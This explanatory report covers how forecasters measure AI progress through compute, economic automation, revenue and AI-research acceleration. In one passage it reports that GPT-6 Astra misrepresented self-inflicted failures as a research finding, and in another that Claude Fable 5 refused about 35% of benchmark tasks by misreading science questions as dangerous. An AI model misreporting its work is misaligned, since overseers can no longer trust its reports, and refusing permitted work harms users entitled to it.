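New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets thresholds for both compute and revenue. According to a summary on JD Supra, the original version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute, plus models distilled from them at a cost of over $5 million. An amendment signed in March 2026 dropped the cost tests. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that a "frontier model" is still one above 10^26 operations, while a "large frontier developer" must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California has the same revenue test.

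The cost test would have changed meaning as computing got cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, 10^26 operations cost about $160 million on the chips Meta used. If the price halved, the same run would cost $80 million and no longer qualify. Revenue is easier to check because accountants audit it, but it measures a company's sales. A well-funded start-up with no products could train the world's most capable model without becoming a large developer. A company with enough advertising revenue would qualify with its first frontier model.

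Legislators also expect to revise these thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must adjust the EU threshold when technology requires it, and Erben and colleagues already recommend raising it to 10^26. From 2027, a California state department will advise the Legislature on redefining SB 53's scope. Forecasters can avoid this problem by using a fixed amount of compute instead of a legal category. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) predicted that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. That target will keep its meaning if the EU raises its threshold, unlike a forecast of how many models the EU presumes to be risky.

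### Costa's audit of the public record

Resolving Kumar and Manning's forecast still requires knowing how much compute was used to train each model. Costa planned to forecast AI milestones but audited the data instead after finding that it couldn't support the forecast. The audit covers 62 systems up to August 2026, 35 with openly available weights and 27 closed.

All 35 open systems have a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed ones don't, including all those released in 2026. By contrast, 26 of the closed systems have a METR time horizon, and none of the open ones do. Anyone fitting a curve that relates compute to time horizons therefore has only seven systems to use, all of them closed.

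Companies choose which training compute figures to disclose, and the gaps are concentrated in the newest closed models, which matter most to a forecaster. Epoch AI looks for undisclosed large models partly by checking which ones match the benchmark scores of models known to exceed 10^25 FLOP. This is sensible, but it makes the record of compute depend partly on capability, so a large training run that produced a weak model would be easy to miss.

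Costa also counted 71 quantitative results in the record, of which 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme and only six from peer-reviewed publications. METR's share is probably inflated, because 52 is two results, a 50% and an 80% horizon, for each of the 26 systems. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 58%. The record would still depend heavily on one organisation's tasks and methods, and an error in those would affect all of METR's results.

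The audit then tested whether scores from an old version of a test can be joined to those from a new one. Costa fitted a straight line to the scores of systems tested on both versions. A slope of 1 means the new version shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the measured pace of progress unchanged.

The ratio of about 1.2 doublings mentioned earlier for METR's versions 1.0 and 1.1 is a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A seven-month doubling time on the old version would become 5.8 months on the new one, with a range of 5.0 to 6.9 months across the interval. The estimate uses seven systems, and leaving out any one of them gives a slope between 1.126 and 1.275.

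For MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, whether the pace appears to have changed depends on how the analyst treats percentages. The slope was 0.976 (0.793 to 1.159) using log-odds, so the pace looks unchanged, but it was 1.312 using raw percentages and 1.984 using their logarithms. With only six systems, the comparison could reliably detect a departure from 1 only if it was about 25% or larger. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take 23 systems for the MMLU tests and 31 for METR's.

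The audit is a preprint by a single author. The author selected the 62 systems for a particular analysis, so the percentages describe that sample rather than AI models in general. Costa lists four relevant systems that the audit leaves out. The fitted lines treat the old scores as exact, and MMLU-Pro is a different test from MMLU, with different questions and more answer options. The gap in compute data is the most solid finding, because anyone can check whether a company has published a figure.

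### Effective compute

Even a complete record would leave out improvements in algorithms, which let developers get the same result from fewer operations. Some forecasters therefore use effective compute, which is physical compute C multiplied by an efficiency factor A:

E = C × A.

A is the compute needed to reach a given result with a reference year's algorithms, divided by the compute needed with current ones. If matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have taken 10^27 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, A is 10 and the model's effective compute is 10^27 FLOP in 2022 terms. Cotra's forecast for Open Philanthropy likewise expressed the compute needed for transformative AI in terms of 2020 algorithms.

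Nobody can directly measure A, the multiplier that converts physical compute into effective compute. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of text prediction had halved about every eight months, with an interval from 5 to 14 months. Over four years, the central estimate gives an A of 64, while the ends of the interval give about 11 and about 780. Two people who agreed on the number of physical operations could therefore disagree about effective compute by a factor of about 70.

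The effect on a forecast is smaller but still noticeable. If physical compute doubles every six months, a thousandfold increase in effective compute takes 2.3 years at the fast end of the interval and 3.5 years at the slow end.

Measured gains in efficiency also depend on the choice of test. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after extra training on synthetic data, which used about 2% of the original compute. This was a huge gain in efficiency on those problems, but small models like this seem to lack the flexibility of larger ones in other subjects, so a broader test would show a smaller gain. The measured gain also depends on whether better training data counts as an algorithmic improvement. Rerunning old methods at today's scale would answer some of these questions, but Erben and colleagues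 consider such experiments prohibitively expensive.

Effective compute is closer than raw FLOP to what forecasters care about. But to measure it, a resolver has to choose a reference year, a test and a method of extrapolation, so two resolvers could reach different answers without either making a mistake.

### Chips and electricity

Forecasters can also look further up the supply chain, at chip sales and data-centre power, which leave better public records than individual training runs do. Chipmakers publish audited accounts, and a large data centre needs permits and a grid connection.

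Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that the power needed to train leading models doubles every year, while training compute grows about fourfold. More efficient chips, less precise arithmetic and longer training runs account for the difference. A twofold disagreement therefore shifts a forecast based on power by a year and one based on training compute by about six months. For installed Nvidia computing power, the shift is about 10 months, which is the doubling time in the estimate mentioned earlier.

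Estimates of data centre power or chip sales could easily differ by a factor of two depending on the definition used. A data centre's power could mean what its owner has contracted for, what the site can draw or what the chips use without the cooling. Chip sales in dollars rise with prices even if the number of chips doesn't, and they leave out chips that Google designs for its own use. A question writer can settle each of these definitions in a sentence, but can't make a company disclose its training compute.

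Hardware records can put a ceiling on the missing figures. In July 2024, xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 chips of the type Meta used for Llama. Running all of them for four months at 40% utilisation would provide about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so a claim that xAI trained a model there that year with 10^28 FLOP would be implausible. But the ceiling doesn't show whether the chips were training one model, running experiments or serving customers.

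### Does compute say enough about capability?

Strong evidence links training compute to broad trends in AI capabilities. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute were better at predicting text, and compute also predicts average benchmark performance to some extent. However, it predicts performance on individual tasks poorly. Critics of compute targets argue that a forecaster could measure compute perfectly and still learn little about what AI can do.

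Later training further weakens the link between training compute and capability. AllenAI trained its Tülu model, which was built on Llama 3.1 405B, on preferred and rejected answers. This took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, some 80,000 times less than the original training, yet Erben and colleagues report that the method raised an average score from 58.2 to 61.2. That gain is small, but the added compute is too small to show up in any training-compute trend. Reasoning models also improve when they use more computation to answer a question, which doesn't count as training compute.

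Erben and colleagues still favour using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, but they advise against treating a fixed number of operations as a fixed level of capability. Their approach is reasonable for a regulator, who can examine the models afterwards, but a forecaster who uses compute as a proxy for transformative AI can't follow up with such an examination.

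Suppose two forecasters agree on when somebody will first train a model with 10^29 FLOP, but one thinks transformative AI needs that much and the other thinks it needs 10^33. Their dates for transformative AI are 13.3 doublings of training compute apart, which is more than six and a half years at the current pace and longer if growth slows. Better rules for counting FLOP would not narrow that gap.

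## Economic automation, output and revenue

Economic targets measure how much work AI takes over, how fast an economy grows or how much customers pay for AI, so forecasters don't have to infer capability from compute. But they still have to choose weights, prices and accounting rules, and those choices can change the result more than a year of AI progress does.

### What "share of work automated" can mean

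People quote three different measures as the share of work that AI has automated. Suppose the staff of an accounting firm do ten kinds of task. AI could do six of them, and the firm uses it for two, which used to account for 5% of the payroll. The firm's automation share is 60% counting the tasks AI could do, 20% counting the tasks it does, and 5% counting the wages once paid for those tasks.

Most estimates of what AI could do come from exposure studies. GovAI's *Predicting AI’s Impact on Work* explains that researchers usually start from a database such as O*NET, the US government's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. They ask AI experts whether AI could do each task, or they write a rubric that sorts tasks by traits such as "physical" and "routine". This method is cheap and covers many jobs, but the catalogue describes each task in only a line or so, which leaves out much of what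 makes the task hard.

### Why automated work can vanish from the figures

Some tasks matter more than others, which is a reason to weight them by what people pay for them, but automation changes those weights. Suppose an economy has only two tasks, drafting documents and nursing. In 2025 people do 100 units of each at $10 a unit, so each task makes up half of all spending. AI then takes over drafting, gets cheaper and starts on nursing, while human nurses still charge $10.

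| Year | What AI does | Spending on AI's work | All spending | AI's share, current spending | AI's share, 2025 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Half of drafting (50 units at $10) | $500 | $2,000 | 25% | 25% |
| 2035 | All drafting (200 units at $1) | $200 | $1,200 | 17% | 50% |
| 2040 | All drafting (300 units at $0.10), a fifth of nursing (20 units at $1) | $50 | $850 | 6% | 60% |

AI does more of the work in each successive row, yet its share of current spending falls from 25% to 6%. Current wages are an even worse guide to how much work AI does, because only nurses earn wages by 2035 and the tasks AI has taken over account for 0% of that year's total.

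Whether the share falls depends on demand. In the example, the price of drafting drops to a tenth between 2030 and 2035, so spending on it would stay the same only if people bought ten times as much. They buy twice as much, so spending falls by 80%.

AI hasn't reached that stage. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality fell about 16-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. They tracked the cheapest model at each level of performance on an online marketplace, where the price per token fell 35-fold a year, then adjusted for answers getting 2.2 times longer. The quantity of output rose about 39-fold a year, so spending still grew by more than 140% a year. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate of the price decline is similar, at 13-fold a year.

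Computer chip output grew enormously for decades, but chips remained a modest share of GDP, partly because each generation offered the same performance at a much lower price. A forecaster who tracked the spread of computing by that share would have missed most of it.

### Fixing the weights to one year

The obvious fix is to keep the weights of a base year, as in the last column of the table. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) does this by weighting the tasks that AI "could readily automate" by their value in 2020. If AI makes legal research almost free in 2030, legal research still has its 2020 weight.

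Davidson's wording also separates ability from adoption. "Readily" means that firms could profitably hand the task to AI with less than a year of engineering and reorganising, whether or not they have done so. The profit condition still makes the test depend on prices, because a task may pass in a country with high wages and fail in one with low wages.

The base year also differs between sources. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* weights tasks by their share of output in 2020, while Davidson's forum summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, uses their value in 2022. The weights are probably similar, but the 2020 lockdowns could have shifted them, so anyone resolving a forecast would need to know which year to use.

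Fixed task weights leave out new tasks. Around three quarters of American workers farmed in 1800, and fewer than 2% do today. Using the weights of 1800, machines had automated most American work by the middle of the twentieth century, yet nearly everyone who wanted a job had one, because people had moved to work that hardly existed in 1800. AI could likewise take over all the cognitive tasks of 2020 while people earned their living from tasks that nobody did then. Fixed weights can also understate what AI does. If AI reads every contract a company has ever signed, which no company would have paid lawyers to do, that work has a weight of zero.

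Valuing AI output at old prices can also exaggerate its economic contribution. Korinek and McKelvey calculate an "AI GDP", the value that AI computation adds to the US economy. At current prices it was $251 billion in 2025, about the size of the country's airline industry. In 2023 dollars and adjusted for quality, it was $31 trillion, roughly as much as the entire US economy, but nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices.

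A question writer can avoid prices by asking what percentage fewer human hours it takes to produce what people produced in, say, 2023. In the two-task economy, the answer for 2035 would be 50%. But somebody still has to decide which replacements count, such as whether a self-checkout till does the same job as a cashier.

### Testing AI on paid work

Evaluators can give AI real work tasks instead of asking experts which tasks it could do. OpenAI published GDPval, the best-known test of this kind, in September 2025. OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, favouring those that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of digital work. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own jobs and completed them. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with the human's without knowing which was which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported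 that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons. Three months later it reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

The Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects that clients paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GPT-5.2 met this standard on 2.5% of projects. The same model matched professionals about 71% of the time on another test of economically valuable work.

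The best score on the Remote Labor Index has since risen to 15.8%, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached in July 2026. That is 38 of the index's 240 projects, compared with 6 for the best system at the benchmark's release less than a year earlier. Part of the rise comes from the setup, in which the newer models could operate graphical software and a second AI agent criticised their work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety also gave Fable 5 a budget of $150 per project and the other models $50, because Fable 5 costs more per token.

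Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge. It set the judge's pass mark so that the pass rate for four earlier systems matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

A judge has to open the files in professional software and inspect them, which AI agents are still bad at. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but a judge had to open its 3D model to see that it was crude and untextured. As with the corrections to FrontierMath, changing the judge hardly changed the ranking of the systems, so the choice of judge matters mainly for questions with a threshold. The best score doubled about 2.7 times in less than a year, so overstating a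 score 2.9-fold would make it appear to reach a threshold up to seven months early.

On the Remote Labor Index, a model's success rate doesn't fall as projects take people longer. Models still can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A forecaster therefore can't estimate the share of remote work a model can do by counting the jobs that are shorter than its METR time horizon.

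Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, using the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026 it tested six models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the marking rubric. Epoch AI would need 100% to hand a task over. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as a finding about the models. Hong's test the following month, mentioned earlier, had the same outcome for newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

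Epoch AI had also dropped a basic charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Staff now partly automate that step. As in the two-task economy, a task was removed from the measure once AI could do it. If the 11 remaining tasks averaged 65% and the chart task would have scored 100%, keeping it would have raised the average to about 68%. Anyone forecasting the average score needs to specify how to treat tasks that AI has already taken over.

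Refusals complicate all these tests. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. It misclassified science questions as dangerous requests about biology or hacking and passed the work to Claude Opus 4.8. If refusals count as failures, Fable 5 could have scored at most about 65%, regardless of its capability. Counting them this way is right for measuring what customers can buy, but it can understate what the AI could do.

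### Usage, and why the figures are so far apart

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks which work tasks people use Claude for, using software to sort a large sample of conversations into the tasks listed in O*NET. The first report, in February 2025, found that people were using Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of occupations. By January 2026 the figure was 49%. The later figure combines several reports and keeps counting any task that has appeared once, so it can rise more easily than it can fall.

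A conversation about a task isn't evidence that Claude did it well or that the user works in the associated occupation. For example, a student's request for help with a contract-law essay may be counted as a lawyer's task. The index also covers only one company's customers, including many programmers.

| Instrument | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | An expert finds the AI's work at least as good as a professional's | 71% of comparisons (GPT-5.2) |
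| Remote Labor Index | A client would accept the whole project | 2.5% of projects (GPT-5.2), 16% (Fable 5) |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | The work meets the rubric for employees | 65% of rubric items, but no complete task |
| Anthropic Economic Index | People bring the task to Claude | A quarter or more of the tasks in 49% of occupations |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each test counts as a success. The models Epoch AI tested scored 65% when counting rubric items but 0% when counting finished tasks, for the same work. Results also differ because the tests cover different kinds of work. GDPval's tasks mostly end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation, and the instructions include the files the worker needs. Many projects in the Remote Labor Index need 3D modelling or video editing, where one visible flaw can spoil the whole project.

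Evaluators also disagree about which work to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, is a mistake because AI's effects are so uneven. Their test has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. This selection is reasonable for tracking the best models, but a score on the test is weak evidence of the share of an economy's work that AI could do.

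### When would world output grow by 30% a year?

Growth targets don't require a list of tasks. Cotra's definition of transformative AI implies growth of around 30% a year, but the criteria for resolving "world output grows by 30% in a year" need to specify whether one such year is enough or the pace must last, whose estimate counts, and whether later revisions can change the answer. They also need to state that growth is adjusted for inflation. The method of adding up countries matters a little too, since the International Monetary Fund's figure for world growth is usually about half a point higher when it weights countries by purchasing power instead of market exchange rates.

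Revisions to GDP can be large by ordinary standards. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) illustrates one gap in the data with a simplified example. Nvidia pays a foreign factory $10,000 to make a chip and sells the chip to a foreign server maker for $40,000. An American data centre then buys it for $50,000. US statisticians add the $50,000 as investment and subtract it again as an import. They should also add $30,000 as an export, for the value that Nvidia's designers created in the US. But customs has no record of an export because the chip never left an American port, so these transactions add nothing to measured US GDP.

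Epoch AI estimates that omitting Nvidia's contribution from US GDP has lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. Taiwan's statisticians correctly leave it out of their figures too, so it is missing from every country's GDP and from world output. International guidelines already call for a correction, but it could take years. If Nvidia's profits keep growing at their current rate, the gap could approach two percentage points by the end of 2028.

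That gap could decide a question about whether AI has raised American growth by half a point, but it hardly matters for a 30% target. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so even two missing points of American growth would amount to only half a point of world growth.

Quality is a much bigger problem. When a product improves but its price stays the same, statistical agencies try to count the improvement as more output, but they do it cautiously. Korinek and McKelvey say that quality-adjusted price falls of 20% to 30% a year are already outliers in official statistics, while their own price index for AI output falls by 94% a year. If all the improvement passed into final output, it would have added about two points to US growth in 2024 and four in 2025. They give this as an upper bound, since a higher benchmark score may be worth little to the person using the model. The effect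 roughly doubles each year because AI spending more than doubles. Three more doublings would take it from four points in 2025 to 32 in 2028, so with a generous enough price index the US could reach 30% growth within a few years without anyone noticing much difference.

Earlier research on the internet and computers found that statisticians missed some output, but too little to explain the slowdown in productivity growth. Korinek and McKelvey accept that, and don't claim that mismeasured AI moves headline GDP much today. They expect AI to be different later because it may replace workers, whereas earlier technologies helped people work, which limited the gains to what people could do with them. AI would then compete with workers on price, and its price might stop falling so fast. Its growing output would show up in GDP, perhaps abruptly.

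A 30% growth target is robust because the threshold is high, but this also means it would be reached late. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion a year in August 2026. It calculates that this revenue would match today's world economy in about six years if it tripled every year, though it calls this extrapolation very naive. On the same trend, and treating revenue as output, the two companies would add their first percentage point to world growth in a little over two and a half years. They would not add 30 points until three years after that, when their sales would be nearly half the size of today's world economy. By then, a planner waiting for official growth to reach 30% would have had years of more useful warnings.

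### Revenue and the date shift

Companies report revenue several times a year, and accountants check some of the figures, but the figures still depend on what counts as a sale. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $70 billion, a figure that counted sales through partners in full. Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) then put it at about $50 billion, and Fortune reported in December that it was still around that level.

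When a customer buys OpenAI's models through a cloud provider, OpenAI normally records only the share the provider passes on. Anthropic records the full price for its own cloud sales. If a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $60, OpenAI's method gives $40 in revenue and Anthropic's gives $100. Both methods count real payments, but You and Bye point out that the difference inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's.

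The two figures for OpenAI differ by a factor of 1.4, which is about half a doubling. By You and Bye's figures, OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to over $40 billion, so it doubled about every seven and a half months. The date shift depends on whether that continues:

| Quantity | Doubling time | Date shift for a factor of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue, if it triples each year | 7.6 months | 3.7 months |
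| OpenAI's revenue, if it grows by 30% a year | 2.6 years | 15 months |
| A share of wages that grows by 3% a year | 23 years | 11 years |

While OpenAI's revenue was growing fast, the accounting dispute made less than four months' difference to when the company would reach a given level of sales. But Fortune described revenue as having barely changed in two months. If OpenAI's growth were slowing to that of a mature technology company, the same dispute would make more than a year's difference. For an automation share that rises from 10% to only 10.3% in a year, two definitions that differ by a factor of 1.4 give dates more than a decade apart.

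The word "annual" needs defining too. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) gives a quarterly figure equivalent to $46 billion a year. By the end of July, Anthropic's reported run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $65 billion. The two figures can both be right if sales were doubling about every five months. A forecaster could also wait until a company's sales over the previous twelve months reached the threshold. For a company that triples its sales each year, that would happen about five and a half months after its run rate reached the same threshold.

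Accounting methods can also affect which company is ahead. Epoch AI extrapolated revenue growth of about tenfold a year for Anthropic and 3.4-fold for OpenAI, and found that Anthropic might overtake OpenAI in mid-2026. It did so in the second quarter, according to TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. The forecast was good for the published numbers, but if OpenAI had counted partner sales the way Anthropic does, and this had made its revenue 1.4 times as large, the same trends would have crossed almost four months later.

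### Is the economy the right thing to forecast?

Supporters of economic targets can point out that it is harder for companies to train a model for a market than for a test. You and Bye note that customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic almost $10 billion a month, which is solid evidence that they find the models useful. Revenue also has no maximum, so it won't saturate the way MMLU did. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses revenue in one of its three methods for estimating when AI could take over a leading lab's programming, and all three give similar dates. That is mildly reassuring, but the methods share the rest of the forecasting model, so an error there could affect all three.

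The main objection is that these targets measure adoption. You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, because many potential customers haven't started using it. AI could also improve a lot without much effect on sales. Hong and colleagues suggest that economic effects lag because a person still has to check and correct work that meets 65% of a standard, while people hand over a task once AI reaches 100% on it. If many tasks are at 90%, the economic figures could stay flat until shortly before they jump.

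Revenue also leaves out use that nobody pays for. OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of people for free, so their use adds no subscription revenue, however much work it saves them. AI companies can also use a model for their own research before they sell it, so a forecaster who watched only sales could miss the most important period.

Adoption is still the right target for some purposes. A finance ministry that depends on income tax needs to know when wages will shrink, and an AI that could replace accountants doesn't reduce its receipts until employers use it. But Korinek and McKelvey argue that such a ministry should track AI's productive capacity as well as its revenue, because ten-year budget projections based on conventional data would give too little weight to a sudden loss of wage income. Adoption figures are much less useful to someone who needs safeguards in place before AI can do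 most work. That person needs to know what share of a base year's tasks AI could do, and the tests that come closest to measuring this cover 240 freelance projects and 11 tasks from one research institute.

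## Automation of AI research and milestones companies declare

An AI that could do AI research would help to build its own successor, which might then do the research even faster. If that feedback were strong, AI could be close to transforming the world while wages and GDP still looked normal, so many forecasters now try to predict when AI research will be automated. The AI Futures Project's automated coder is one milestone they use. Another is 99% automation of AI research and development, which a simple model by Thomas Kwa in METR's *Notes* predicts in about 2032.

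Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at coding and research for internal use. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so these proportions may not represent the field. If the 17 are right, outsiders will depend on the companies' own records.

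METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, none of them public.

The target is also ambiguous. Field and colleagues asked about AI systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. They had loosened this from an earlier definition, which required AI to replace any remote research worker at a leading company. Today's systems easily meet the looser definition but not the earlier one.

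For greater precision, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a "3X acceleration" in terms of the growth of effective compute. METR worked on the wording with the Forecasting Research Institute and other experts, but still saw signs that some participants had understood it differently. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, tripling the pace would mean thousandfold growth a year, but a hurried forecaster might assume thirtyfold.

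### Six measures of one company

By autumn 2026 there were at least six figures for how far Anthropic's models had taken over or sped up research:

| Measure | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code | Code contributions written by Claude, September 2026 | Over 90% |
| Volume of code | Daily code per engineer, compared with 2024 | Over 45 times |
| Research led | Research and development work led by Claude, August 2026 | 26% |
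| Staff polls | How much faster staff thought they worked, October 2026 | About 12 times |
| Fixed task | Human hours needed to match a result, using a newer model instead of an older one | 1.8 times fewer |
| Capability index | Pace of gains in benchmark scores, compared with the pace before October 2025 | 1.9 times |

Both figures for code come from Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing. Claude can write nearly all the code without doing most of the research, because people still review the results and choose what to build. The share of code Claude writes also has less than ten percentage points left to rise, so a forecaster who used it as a proxy for research automation would see almost no further progress, whatever happened to research.

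Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development put the share of work that Claude "led" under human supervision at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and deciding whether Claude led a piece of work takes more judgment than deciding whether it wrote a line of code. If Anthropic changed the rating model between February and August, that change could account for some of the increase.

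Counting hours gives a very different share. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. By that count, agents did 76% of the work (3.1 of 4.1 days). But an agent may achieve much more or less in an hour than a human does, and high-level planning made up a very small fraction of the agents' output.

The staff estimates come from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the October answers averaged about 12 times for the most capable internal model, and that METR treated them as very loose evidence. METR had already criticized Anthropic's more formal survey in its original review of the February risk report (METR, 2026). It objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer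 as a no.

If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, people would finish 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. To reach the 12 times figure, they would have to save 92% of their time. Claude presumably helps with much of the work it doesn't lead, so both figures could be accurate, but someone forecasting "the speed-up at Anthropic" could use either.

Even a correct figure for individual staff would overstate the effect on AI progress, because experiments still have to wait for computing power. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates a speed-up of 1.6 times for engineering but only about 1.15 times for AI progress overall.

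### Old tasks, new tasks and value

METR distinguishes between AI's uplift on old tasks, its uplift on new tasks, and its uplift in value, and shows that the three can differ substantially when people change what they work on.

Suppose a researcher used to spend 2 hours of an 8-hour day on coding and 6 hours on everything else. AI makes the coding ten times as fast and doesn't help with anything else. Because an hour of coding now produces so much more, the researcher spends 4 hours a day on it.

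- The old day's work would now take 6.2 hours, so the uplift on old tasks is 8 / 6.2, or 1.3.
- The new day's work would have taken 44 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 44 / 8, or 5.5.
- The uplift in value is somewhere in between, because the researcher didn't think most of the extra code was worth writing before.

In a July 2026 note for METR (2026), Kwa used a standard economic formula for this in-between figure:

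U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

Here β is the share of time spent coding before AI, and g is the speed-up on coding. The elasticity σ measures how easily extra code makes up for less of everything else. In the example, β is 0.25 and g is 10. If the researcher split the day evenly because that produced the most value, σ must be about 1.48, which makes U about 2.3. The same researcher's uplift is therefore 1.3, 2.3 or 5.5, depending on the definition.

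Kwa then worked backwards from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as before AI. When σ is 1, people keep spending the same share of their time on code, so g is 8 and the formula becomes U = 8^β. The uplift is 1.5 if coding used to take 20% of a researcher's time, 2.1 if it took 35% and 2.8 if it took half. Setting σ to 0.5 or 2 changes these results by at most 5%.

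Kwa concluded that the uplift for individual researchers was plausibly more than double, but others at METR disagreed. The formula allows for extra code being worth less than the code people wrote before, but it still assumes the amount of code is a fair measure of coding output, and AI may simply write longer programs.

Self-reports also vary with the question asked. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about the speed and the value of their work. The workers reported becoming about three times as fast, but the median change in value was 1.4 to 2 times. METR thinks there are reasons to doubt even the lower figures.

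### Randomised studies

Randomised trials don't depend on people's impressions. In METR's first one, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers were allowed to use AI on a randomly chosen subset of their tasks. They took about 20% longer when they could use it. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In the raw results, developers from the first trial worked about 1.2 times as fast when allowed to use AI, and new recruits 1.04 times as fast, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect.

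In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider these results unreliable and probably too low. More developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

A trial of this kind becomes less reliable as AI improves, because the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to give it up for half their tasks. A large speed-up would therefore be very hard to detect. A 2025 forecast that "METR will measure a twofold speed-up by 2027" could resolve as false even if the speed-up happened.

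METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which every participant had an AI model, either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

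Nobody had to work without AI, and everyone had the same task, so people couldn't switch to work that suited the AI. But the 1.8 compares Fable 5 with an earlier AI, Opus 4.6, while METR's earlier trials compared AI with no AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast on this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 doubled their speed, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. The task is also a single optimisation problem with an easily measured result, which is the kind of work current AI does best.

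### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR staff who worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR wouldn't be surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

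Progress that would have taken four years at the old pace takes 3.1 years at 1.3 times the speed and 1.3 years at 3 times the speed, so the forecast date varies by 21 months across that range.

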